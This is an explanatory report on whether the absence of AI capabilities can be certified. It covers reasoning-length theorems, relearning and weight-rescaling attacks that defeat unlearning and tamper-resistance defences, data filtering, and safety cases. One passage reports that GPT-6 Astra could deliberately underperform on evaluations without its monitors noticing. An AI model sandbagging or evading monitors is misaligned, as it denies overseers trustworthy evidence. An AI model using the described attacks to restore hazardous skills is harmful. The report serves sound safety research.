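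### How many steps a task needs

Other theorems set a minimum length for the chain. *Parity* is the task of deciding whether a list of *N* bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that any correct chain for parity must grow at least in proportion to *N*. Their proof needs no unproved assumption, but it uses the idealised attention in which each head draws on exactly one position.

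The proof fixes some of the input bits so as to attract the attention heads. With the right choice, a large share of the bits stays free, and every internal value then depends on at most *k* of them, where *k* doesn't grow with *N*. If the model has *H* heads in each of *L* layers, fixing about *k* × *H* × *L* more bits is enough to fix one token of the chain. For a chain of *T* tokens, fixing

$$k \times H \times L \times T$$

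more bits fixes the whole chain and the answer. If *T* is small compared with *N*, some bits are still free. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the model must be wrong for one of the two inputs.

Amiri and colleagues show that chains must also grow at least linearly for multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. They also show that some of the yes-or-no tasks that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do need no chain, while the rest need one that grows linearly.

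None of this carries over directly to commercial models. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* notes that two layers of softmax attention can solve parity without a chain. That solution requires precision that grows with the input, because fixed precision keeps a single pass inside AC⁰, and mathematicians have proved that parity lies outside it. He and colleagues cite a bound on the accuracy of a circuit with *s* gates and depth *d*:

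$$\frac12 + 2^{-\kappa n/(\log s)^{d-1}},$$

where *κ* is a positive constant. This bound needs no unproved assumption and covers softmax models with fixed precision, so it seems to be just what a certifier needs. But take a circuit with a trillion gates and a depth of ten, and set *κ* to 1. The logarithm of *s* is about 40, and 40⁹ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The bound doesn't exclude perfect accuracy until the input has more than 260 trillion bits.

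*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) points out that fixed precision also makes all the attention weights round to zero beyond some length, but this length is also enormous. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for how many positions can keep a non-zero weight. For bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the result is at least about 10³⁸.

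A chain with unlimited steps can carry out any computation, and Brösamle and Eckstein also show that a modest number of tokens is enough. Their low-precision transformers can simulate a Turing machine using a number of tokens proportional to its input length plus its running time. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for this in contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They construct the weights and don't claim that training would find them.

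| Result | Unproved assumption | Input length | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass can't compose rearrangements (He and colleagues) | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, in a slightly stronger form | All lengths beyond an unknown point | Any fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision |
| One pass can't compute parity (He and colleagues) | None | All lengths beyond a very large one | Any fixed-depth transformer with fixed precision |
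| Chains for parity must grow with the input (Amiri and colleagues) | None | Growing lengths | Idealised, with hard attention |
| A chain proportional to input length plus running time is enough (Brösamle and Eckstein) | None | Up to any chosen length | Softmax with rounding, constructed weights |
| Accuracy collapses after about 8, 30 or 110 rearrangements (He and colleagues) | Not a theorem | Specific lengths | Small trained models |

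### Looking up and working out

Even a sharp bound at realistic lengths would exclude only tasks that require long sequences of computation, and recalling a fact isn't one of them. Suppose a circuit has to answer a fixed list of questions. It can use one AND gate per question, with NOT gates on some of the inputs, so that each AND gate outputs 1 only for its own question. Each bit of the answer is then an OR of the gates for the questions whose answers have a 1 in that place. This circuit has three levels of gates whether it stores ten facts or a billion, so a limit on depth wouldn't exclude any of them, though a limit on size would restrict how many it could store.

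If a bank's AI assistant has memorized a customer's password, it can print the password with one lookup per token. A published recipe for a poison is longer, but the model can produce each line from the title and the line before without working anything out. Many hazardous capabilities consist largely of facts and short procedures like these. A limit on reasoning length could stop a model from combining them in a long derivation, but the model could still recite them.

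Some hazardous tasks may require many steps. In a network intrusion, for instance, each action depends on how the target responded to the last one. The simulated attack that no model in AISI's tests completed with fewer than 30 million tokens is a plausible example. But that figure comes from failed attempts, and nobody has proved that the attack needs that many tokens. A proof would require defining the task mathematically and showing that no shortcut exists, including one the model had memorized.

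Tasks that seem to require reasoning can also need less of it than expected. He et al. erased the reasoning chains of four open models on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most.

### Enforcing the limit

The single-pass theorems apply to answers of one token, or of a fixed number of tokens. They don't cover a chatbot that writes several paragraphs, even one with no separate reasoning stage, because later words can build on earlier ones. He and colleagues mention one commercial model, Jev, that answers in a single pass by giving a probability for each possible answer. It is meant for jobs such as sorting and routing requests.

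A user can get round even this limit by calling a one-pass model repeatedly. If the model can apply one rearrangement to five cards, the user can send it the current order and the next rearrangement, copy the result into a new request, and work through a list of any length. Brösamle and Eckstein analyze an automated version in which a model periodically writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The context then needs to be only as large as the memory the computation requires, however long it runs. In their tests on Sudoku puzzles, small models that wrote summaries could reliably solve very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with one continuous chain failed once the chain got too long. A limit of 1,000 tokens per request therefore does little to restrict what the model can be used to compute unless the deployer also limits the total across requests.

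Tools make the limit even easier to escape. A model that can run code can compose a million rearrangements with a few lines. A user can also do the reasoning elsewhere, perhaps with another model, and paste it into the prompt. He et al. prove that once a successful chain is complete, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it as accurately as the model does.

A limit on output length allows one simple proof that applies to an actual model at a specific length. If every acceptable answer is longer than 1,000 tokens, a model that stops at 1,000 can't produce one in a single response. The proof requires no knowledge of the weights and no assumptions about complexity classes. But it fails if the user can ask for the rest of the answer in another request, or if a shorter answer is acceptable.

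A company that hosts its own model can count tokens across requests, turn off tools and refuse prompts that contain reasoning written elsewhere, although users may open several accounts. As with an output filter, anyone who runs Heron's public weights on their own machine can remove the 1,000-token limit, here by changing a setting.

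## Whether resistance to fine-tuning can be proved

Anyone who has Heron's weights can train the model further, and with enough Perl in the training data it will write Perl again. Its developer might still hope to prove that this would take an attacker a lot of work, by establishing a minimum such as "nobody can restore the skill in fewer than 10,000 training steps".

In each training *step*, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Writing *θ* for the weights and ∇ℓ for the *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the update is

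$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t).$$

In gradient descent, the *learning rate* *η* sets the size of each step. Most practical training methods are refinements of gradient descent.

### A minimum over all attacks

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, spell out what a proof would have to establish. An attack *A* consists of training data, a choice of which weights to train, an update rule and a learning rate. Let *τ*(*A*) be the number of steps the attack needs to bring the loss on the forbidden task down to a chosen level. A certificate is then a number *B* with

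$$B \le \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(A),$$

where 𝒜 is the set of attacks that the claim covers.

If 𝒜 contains one attack, the developer can run it and count the steps. But an attacker who trains on ten examples, one at a time, from a pool of 1,000 has 10³⁰ possible runs, even with everything else fixed. To cover them all, the developer needs a property of the released weights that slows every run.

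### Curvature and the learning rate

An earlier paper from the same group, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, looks for that property in the *curvature* of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Take a loss with two weights,

$$\ell(u,v) = \tfrac12\,(u^2 + C v^2),$$

where *C* is large. The loss is steep along *v* and gentle along *u*. If the learning rate is above 2/*C*, each step overshoots along *v* by more than the last, and training diverges. At a safe rate of 1/*C*, *u* shrinks by a factor of only 1 − 1/*C* per step. Reducing *u* to a hundredth of its starting value takes one step when *C* is 1 and about 4,600 steps when *C* is 1,000.

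For larger models, Rosati and colleagues use two standard results. Let *L* be a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, so *L* is at least as large as the greatest curvature. Let *D* be the distance from the released weights to a set of weights where the loss is flat. If the learning rate is 1/*L*, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most *ε* within

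$$k \ge \frac{L^2 D^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. If the loss is also *convex*, or bowl-shaped, a faster method due to Yurii Nesterov gets within *ε* of the lowest loss once

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1.$$

Both numbers increase with *L* and with *D*. Rosati and colleagues argue that a defender can't change *D* much, because a pre-trained model usually starts close to weights that suit a new task. They therefore try to increase *L*.

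The *singular values* of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. Write *σ*₁ for the largest and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records its curvature. In standard networks, some block of *H* is a product *A*·*B*·*C* in which *B* is one of the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for any choice of singular values *σ*ᵣ(*A*) and *σ*ₛ(*C*),

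$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_s(C)\,\cos\theta_1 \cos\theta_2.$$

The cosines measure how well the three matrices align. If they don't align at all, the right-hand side is zero and the bound is useless. Otherwise, making *σ*₁(*B*) large enough forces the curvature up.

Their method, *SpecDef*, does this without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor *α*, then inserts a layer after each one to cancel the change. In the simplest case, a layer that multiplies its input by 3 becomes one that multiplies by 30,000, followed by one that divides by 10,000. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took under 15 seconds.

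They tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by changing five of its layers. At *α* = 10,000, training diverged at all five learning rates they tried, and the model became useless before it regained the forbidden knowledge. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point, even at *α* = 1 billion. Three optimizers designed to handle curvature also failed once *α* was high enough. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

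### Enough steps and necessary steps

These formulas give a number of steps that is sufficient, but a certificate needs the number that is necessary, and high curvature alone doesn't establish that. Consider a model with two weights whose output is *ab*. The defender releases it with *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.001, so it outputs 1. The attacker wants it to output 2, so the loss is ½(*ab* − 2)². The curvature along *b* is *a*², or a million. Yet with a learning rate of one in a million, a single step moves *b* from 0.001 to 0.002, which raises the output to 2.

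The steep direction was the one the attacker needed. Nesterov's rate is the best possible only in the worst case. Some convex losses with a given curvature make every method of this kind slow, but a particular model's loss may be much easier to minimize. Rosati and colleagues saw this in practice when moderate values of *α* sometimes made training faster. The theorem about *H* guarantees high curvature, and the experiments show that the attacks they tried failed under it, but neither establishes a minimum number of steps for every attack.

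### Undoing the defence

SpecDef's designers acknowledge a more obvious weakness. An attacker can recover each original matrix without any training by multiplying the enlarged layer by its cancelling layer. A defender might try to disguise which layers belong together, so Rosati and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require the attacker to identify the pairs.

Suppose the network has *n* weight matrices and the largest singular value among them is *M*. By inserting at most (*k* − 1)*n* further layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

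$$M^{1/k}$$

while leaving the model's outputs the same. A layer that stretches by 1,000,000 becomes three layers that each stretch by 100. If the defender raises the factor to 10¹², six layers are enough. The defender's multiplier grows exponentially while the attacker's model grows only linearly.

When Rosati and colleagues tried this on a single treated layer of Llama, one extra layer undid a factor of 100,000 and three undid a factor of a billion. The attack required more parameters and time when every layer was treated. SpecDef's own extra layers had already more than doubled the size of a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing a factor of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters as that enlarged model had, and undoing a factor of 10 million took about ten times as many. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

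By a companion theorem, if the training inputs are bounded and the operations between the weight matrices can't stretch their inputs much, only large singular values can raise curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is therefore open to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences may help against accidental damage to a model's safeguards but offer little against a well-resourced attacker. They extend this conclusion to every method that works by slowing training, which goes further than the theorem. A model that has never seen a subject may train slowly because it has more to learn, and adding layers wouldn't teach it the subject.

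### Relearning in tens of steps

A *relearning attack* trains an unlearned model on the topic that its developer tried to remove. Rosati and colleagues ran such attacks on models treated with ten earlier unlearning methods. They counted the training steps until each model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the models.

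| Model | Score before attack | Steps at learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | Not reached by 510 | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR, trained to resist tampering | 29% | Not reached by 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 23% | Not reached by 510 | 70 | 50 |
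| Filtered training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 41% | Not tested | Not reached by 510 | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, nothing removed | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |

The results depend heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps, and someone who tested only that rate might have called it a success. The model in the bottom row, which had nothing removed, also started below 60% and took 10 to 93 steps to get there, so some of the steps in each count went toward learning to do well on this benchmark. At the highest rate, unlearning with ELM added about ten steps.

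Newer work shows the same pattern. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.8% to 38.9%, but fine-tuning on only 100 examples raised it to 61.0% within 25 steps. With the paper's own method, the score rose more slowly but still recovered most of the way, reaching 58.4% after 100 steps.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that even the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. All 21 open-weight models they tested became much more likely to answer harmful requests, while losing at most 10% of their score on a test of general ability. The study concerns refusal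 training rather than the removal of knowledge, but it also shows why attacks should be tried with many settings.

### Filtering the training data

Models trained without the dangerous material have the best empirical record of resisting fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter dropped every flagged document. In the last phase of training, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

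In one study, researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and then attacked them by fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. But the attack was small compared with the original training, using about one token for every 1,800.

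In the relearning table, the strong-filter model reaches 62% after 126 steps. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two groups used different training set-ups and different targets. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training their unfiltered model at about 50% on the benchmark, so reaching 60% requires more than recovering what filtering took away. But the difference shows that "10,000 steps" describes one set of attacks and isn't a property of the model.

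In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues question whether filtering caused the resistance. A transformer's attention layers multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every output the same but changes how the model responds to gradient descent. After 293 steps of plain gradient descent on WMDP-Bio questions, the filtered model had learned to answer 58.5% of its training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When the researchers first multiplied the filtered model's query matrices by 8 and divided its key matrices by 8, it reached 69.3%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one by rescaling it the other way.

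They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. Their figures support a weaker claim. On questions that weren't in the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. Some of the gap therefore remained, though it could be noise, since each model had three runs and the scores varied by several points. The experiment also used one simple optimizer and a short run. It does show that an edit that takes little compute can remove much of an apparent advantage, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a step count.

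### Recovery cost and model size

If filtering protects larger models better, it might eventually become impractical for an attacker to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, since an otherwise useful article may contain one medical sentence. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model saw these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

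The effect grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. These factors measure how little medicine the models learned in the first place, not how much computation an attack would take. To measure resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The version with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the model with filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

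Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measure in absolute terms how much computation it takes to reverse data filtering. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers trained models of five sizes without any viral proteins or their close relatives, then fine-tuned them on the omitted proteins. The table shows the computation needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size, in exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The figures are ranges because the researchers checked the models' performance only at intervals.

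| Parameters | Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

As the model grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the compute in the middle column grew at least 30-fold. Yet the largest entry corresponds to between $47 and $79 of rented computing time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, it is less than half a percent of the compute used in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

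Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The difference may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size of model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Neither study tested models above 3 billion parameters, and the models that worry governments are far larger. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount of fine-tuning needed could plausibly become a real obstacle at that scale, but nobody has measured it.

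After Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained some of its lost ability to make predictions about viral mutations, closing 63% of the original gap. A claim that a model resists any amount of fine-tuning could therefore fail even if it excludes training on the filtered data.

### Why a measured cost is never a floor

Suppose the best attack that anyone has tried takes 10,000 steps. Then

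$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(A) \le 10{,}000,$$

because the minimum over all attacks can't exceed the cost of one of them. The developer needs the inequality to point the other way. More experiments can lower the figure but can't turn it into a guarantee, and the same goes for attacks that fail, since a failed attack bounds only its own cost. Maiwald and colleagues say as much about their own numbers. They tested one kind of attack, full fine-tuning on the removed proteins, and expect that cheaper ones may exist. In one experiment in the October paper by Rosati and colleagues, rescaling a small unlearned model cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25.

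Proving that a model has no information about a task does not give a floor on how much fine-tuning it needs to learn that task. The October paper shows this using a model with a single weight *a* that outputs *ax* for inputs *x* of +1 or −1. The forbidden task is to output *x* itself. At *a* = 0 the model always outputs 0, so its outputs carry no information about the task. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes *a* from 0 to exactly 1, so the model learns the task in a single step.

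The same paper gives a variant with two weights and output *abx*. If both weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, so gradient descent never changes them. This proves resistance to one attack for any number of steps, but the proof has no practical value because an attacker can add a little random noise to the weights and then train as usual.

A proper certificate would have to limit the progress of *every* permitted run over its entire length. If the attacker's learning rate is at most *η* and the training software caps the gradient's length at *c*, then *k* steps move the weights at most a distance of *kηc*. A developer who could prove that no model within that distance does the task would have a certificate for *k* steps. But this requires proving absence for a whole region of models, when proving it for even one is infeasible. The attacker can also change the limits on *η* and *c*.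 And rescaling makes small changes to the weights have larger effects, as in the example with *a* = 1,000, where moving one weight by 0.001 doubled the output.

### Counting the bits that training adds

The number of fine-tuning steps depends on how much the model has to learn and how efficiently the attacker teaches it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, tries to measure how much the model has to learn, in bits, to tell whether fine-tuning elicited an existing ability or taught a new one.

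Suppose a model trains on *n* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and a correct label *yᵢ*. Just before each update, the model gives the correct label some probability *p*. The loss −log₂ *p* is the number of bits it would take to tell the label to someone who has the same model. A label the model expected costs almost nothing, and a surprising one costs a lot. *Excess description length* adds up these costs and subtracts what the finished model would still need for *n* new examples:

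$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here *θ*ᵢ₋₁ is the model before it trains on example *i*, *θ** is the finished model, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is its average loss on new examples. The difference is the part of the training data that the model learned and can use elsewhere.

For example, a model may be able to answer a type of question in four ways but have no information about which one the user wants. If the four ways give four different answers to the first question, the first label takes 2 bits to encode. That label identifies the right way, so later labels take no bits, and the excess description length stays at 2 bits however many examples follow. By contrast, a model that has to learn 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts needs 1 bit for each fact the first time it comes up, for a total of 1,000 bits. If the facts come up at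 random, it takes about 7,500 examples to see them all. If the labels are coin flips, the excess description length is zero, because the finished model predicts new flips no better than before.

Donoway and colleagues expect the bits absorbed per example to fall steadily in elicitation as the training set grows, whereas in teaching they may rise at first, while the model is still learning the pieces it needs. They report experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters that fit this pattern.

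This measure could help a developer understand an attack that has already happened, but it can't easily support a certificate. Donoway and colleagues stress that it depends on the training method. A low value shows that the ability was easy to bring out, but a high value may only mean that the attacker chose a poor method. The measure also depends on the starting model. In their experiments, teaching a model a related skill first cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100, and an attacker can do the same.

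Counting bits does set a minimum on the data an attack needs when the knowledge can't be inferred from anything else. A model with no trace of the table of 100,000 random facts in its weights needs the same 53,000 bits to get 90% of the entries right, whether they arrive in a prompt or in training data. At 15.6 bits per token, any attack needs at least 3,400 tokens of data about the table. This holds for every optimizer, learning rate and rescaling, provided that nothing else the attacker does carries information about the table. But 3,400 tokens fit in a single training batch, so the bound guarantees only one training step. For a skill that follows from what the model already knows, even the minimum amount of data approaches zero.

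### Training without a limit

All this work excludes some attackers. The February paper by Rosati and colleagues excludes anyone who has the resources to train a model from scratch or to *distil* one, which means training it to copy another model's outputs. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), which proposes a defence against teaching a model forbidden material, also excludes retraining from scratch with arbitrary compute. No defence built into the weights could cover those cases, because someone with enough data and computing power can discard the weights, keep the network's design, and train it to do anything a network of that size can do.

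A limit on training steps isn't enough either, since an attacker could replace the weights with those of another model of the same design without taking any steps. The restricted claim about Heron avoids this problem because it covers only the unchanged published weights. A developer who wants the claim to hold after fine-tuning has to state what kind of data the attacker may use and how much, how much computation and which training methods are allowed, and what edits to the weights may be made before training begins.

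## Whether a restricted claim is enough for developers and regulators

When a company is about to release a model, neither the company nor its regulators can wait for a proof that the model lacks a dangerous skill. They have to decide based on tests and judgement. Developers usually ask whether they can confidently rule a capability out, and for their strongest models they often conclude that they can't.

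### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. In an accompanying report, Anthropic defined the capability of concern as significantly helping people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but O'Brien and colleagues quote it as writing that it "could not rule out" the ability. Anthropic's policy calls for the stricter protections both when a model reaches the capability threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it.

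In 2025, OpenAI similarly decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as highly capable in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it was. O'Brien and colleagues also quote a Google DeepMind model card from that year, which warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months reach the company's threshold for harmful help to novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as a pattern across several companies.

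In one later case, a capability that the developer could not rule out proved to be present. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still testing. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

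Developers still make claims of absence, with varying confidence. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Later that year, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's November assessment, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" level for AI self-improvement and the companion model Sol below it. Mowshowitz doubts that either model is at the Critical level in biology, but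 isn't confident of this.

### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three common kinds. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (an *inability argument*), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (a *control argument*), or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (an *alignment argument*).

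An inability argument usually starts from a test that stands in for the dangerous task. Let *s* be the model's score on that test and *T* the lowest score at which experts would start to worry. Let *g* be the elicitation gap, which here is how much higher a real attacker could push the score. The argument needs

$$s + g < T.$$

Testers measure *s* and experts choose *T*, but nobody observes the gap *g*. If *T* is 60% and the model scores 30%, the argument holds for any gap below 30 points. If the model scores 55%, a gap of five points defeats it. In Starace's experiments, the choice of scaffold alone moved one model's score by 14 to 28 points. This is why a rule like Anthropic's requires a model to be well below the threshold, and why claims of absence become harder to defend as models approach it.

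The gap could also be large because the model is sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade monitoring to test how well it could, so the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord. But because Astra can do this, a low score with no alert from its monitors is weaker evidence of inability than it would be for a model that can't.

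### Legal duties and outside reviews

The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a document describing how it manages risk. The code also calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, guard against sandbagging, and match what realistic misusers could get out of the model. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability.

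California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company's framework makes few commitments about elicitation, regulators have few grounds to fine the company for how it does elicitation.

Neither law requires proof that a capability is absent. The EU code comes closest to addressing the elicitation gap, because a developer who matches realistic attackers has reason to think *g* is small. But that reason applies only to the attackers and methods the developer considered at the time.

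Stelling and colleagues, several of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the risk documents of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that deals with thresholds. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion in that part would still have scored only 39% on it. The scores suggest that readers of the documents often can't tell how good a company's elicitation was, but they don't show that it was poor, because they rate written commitments.

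Published test conditions help readers interpret a restricted claim, but they can also raise doubts about it. In one automated biology test, Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, the strongest models kept improving well beyond that limit. The biology task may be different, but a score at only one limit can't show whether Mythos 5.1 would have done better with more tokens.

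Outside testers sometimes get conditions that better support a claim of inability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including one from which OpenAI had removed all biological safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide ability. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance, and SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report. The model scored about 61% on a virology test where experts score about 22%, so the results could not support a claim that it lacked that kind of knowledge.

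### A claim with a budget and an expiry date

A developer who can't prove that a model lacks a capability in general can still publish a limited claim and disclose how it was tested. Others can then check the claim or refute it with a single counterexample. Part of the GPT-6 Astra card takes this form. OpenAI measured how often the model resisted automated attackers as a function of the number of attempts, counting it as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. A model that withstands ten attempts may still fail within a thousand, so a claim of resistance means very little without the number of attempts.

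Heron's developer might want a claim that also covers fine-tuning. Suppose Heron has 8 billion parameters. The developer could publish the following statement that Heron doesn't meet the standard within stated limits.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a Perl program to a written specification |
| Standard | Solve more than 5% of 200 unpublished problems, with ten attempts at each |
| Prompts | Up to 2,000 tokens of English, with no Perl code or documentation |
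| Tools | None |
| Reasoning length | Up to 100,000 tokens per attempt, including the answer |
| Training budget | $10 of rented computing, with any data, training method or edit to the weights, but no use of another model's weights or outputs |
| Method | Two outside teams searched for 60 days each, trying six training methods with 40 settings each, and never met the standard |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as anyone meets the standard within these limits |

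The statement rests on a failed search, so it is not a proof. It is still more useful than saying that tests found no Perl ability, because a critic knows exactly what would refute it.

Cheaper computing can make the claim false without any new discovery. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues reported, a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, $10 would train Heron on about 62 million tokens. If the outside teams found that Heron meets the standard after training on 100 million tokens, which costs $16, the claim would fail once prices dropped by 37.5%. That would take about 16 months if prices halve every two years, so a 12-month expiry date leaves a margin of only about four months. The developer could state the budget in operations instead of dollars. Falling prices would then not make the claim false, but it would cover a shrinking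 share of the attackers who can afford to try.

A better training method, by contrast, shows that the claim was false from the start. Rosati and colleagues made one small unlearned model recover about 11 times faster by rescaling its weights. If a similar trick worked as well on Heron, about 9 million tokens would be enough, at a cost of around $1.50. The attack would have been possible on the day of release, and the outside teams would have missed it. An expiry date can't protect against this, so the statement also lapses as soon as anyone refutes it.

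New tools may leave the statement true but irrelevant. If someone connected Heron to a search engine and let it read Perl manuals, the statement would still hold because it excludes tools, but it would no longer describe how people use the model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained have the same weakness.

A claim's expiry date is useful only if someone can act on it. A company that hosts its own model can test it again, add protections or withdraw it, but Heron's developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to decide whether it would be acceptable for Heron to regain the skill after the claim expires. It would be acceptable for Perl, but a one-year claim doesn't justify publishing the weights if the skill would still be dangerous in two years.

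### What an outsider can check after unlearning

A developer may say that it removed a skill by unlearning, and an outsider may want to confirm this. Yang and Yeung study what such an audit can establish in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026). They taught small models made-up facts, applied various unlearning methods to some of those facts, and compared the resulting models with ones that had never seen them.

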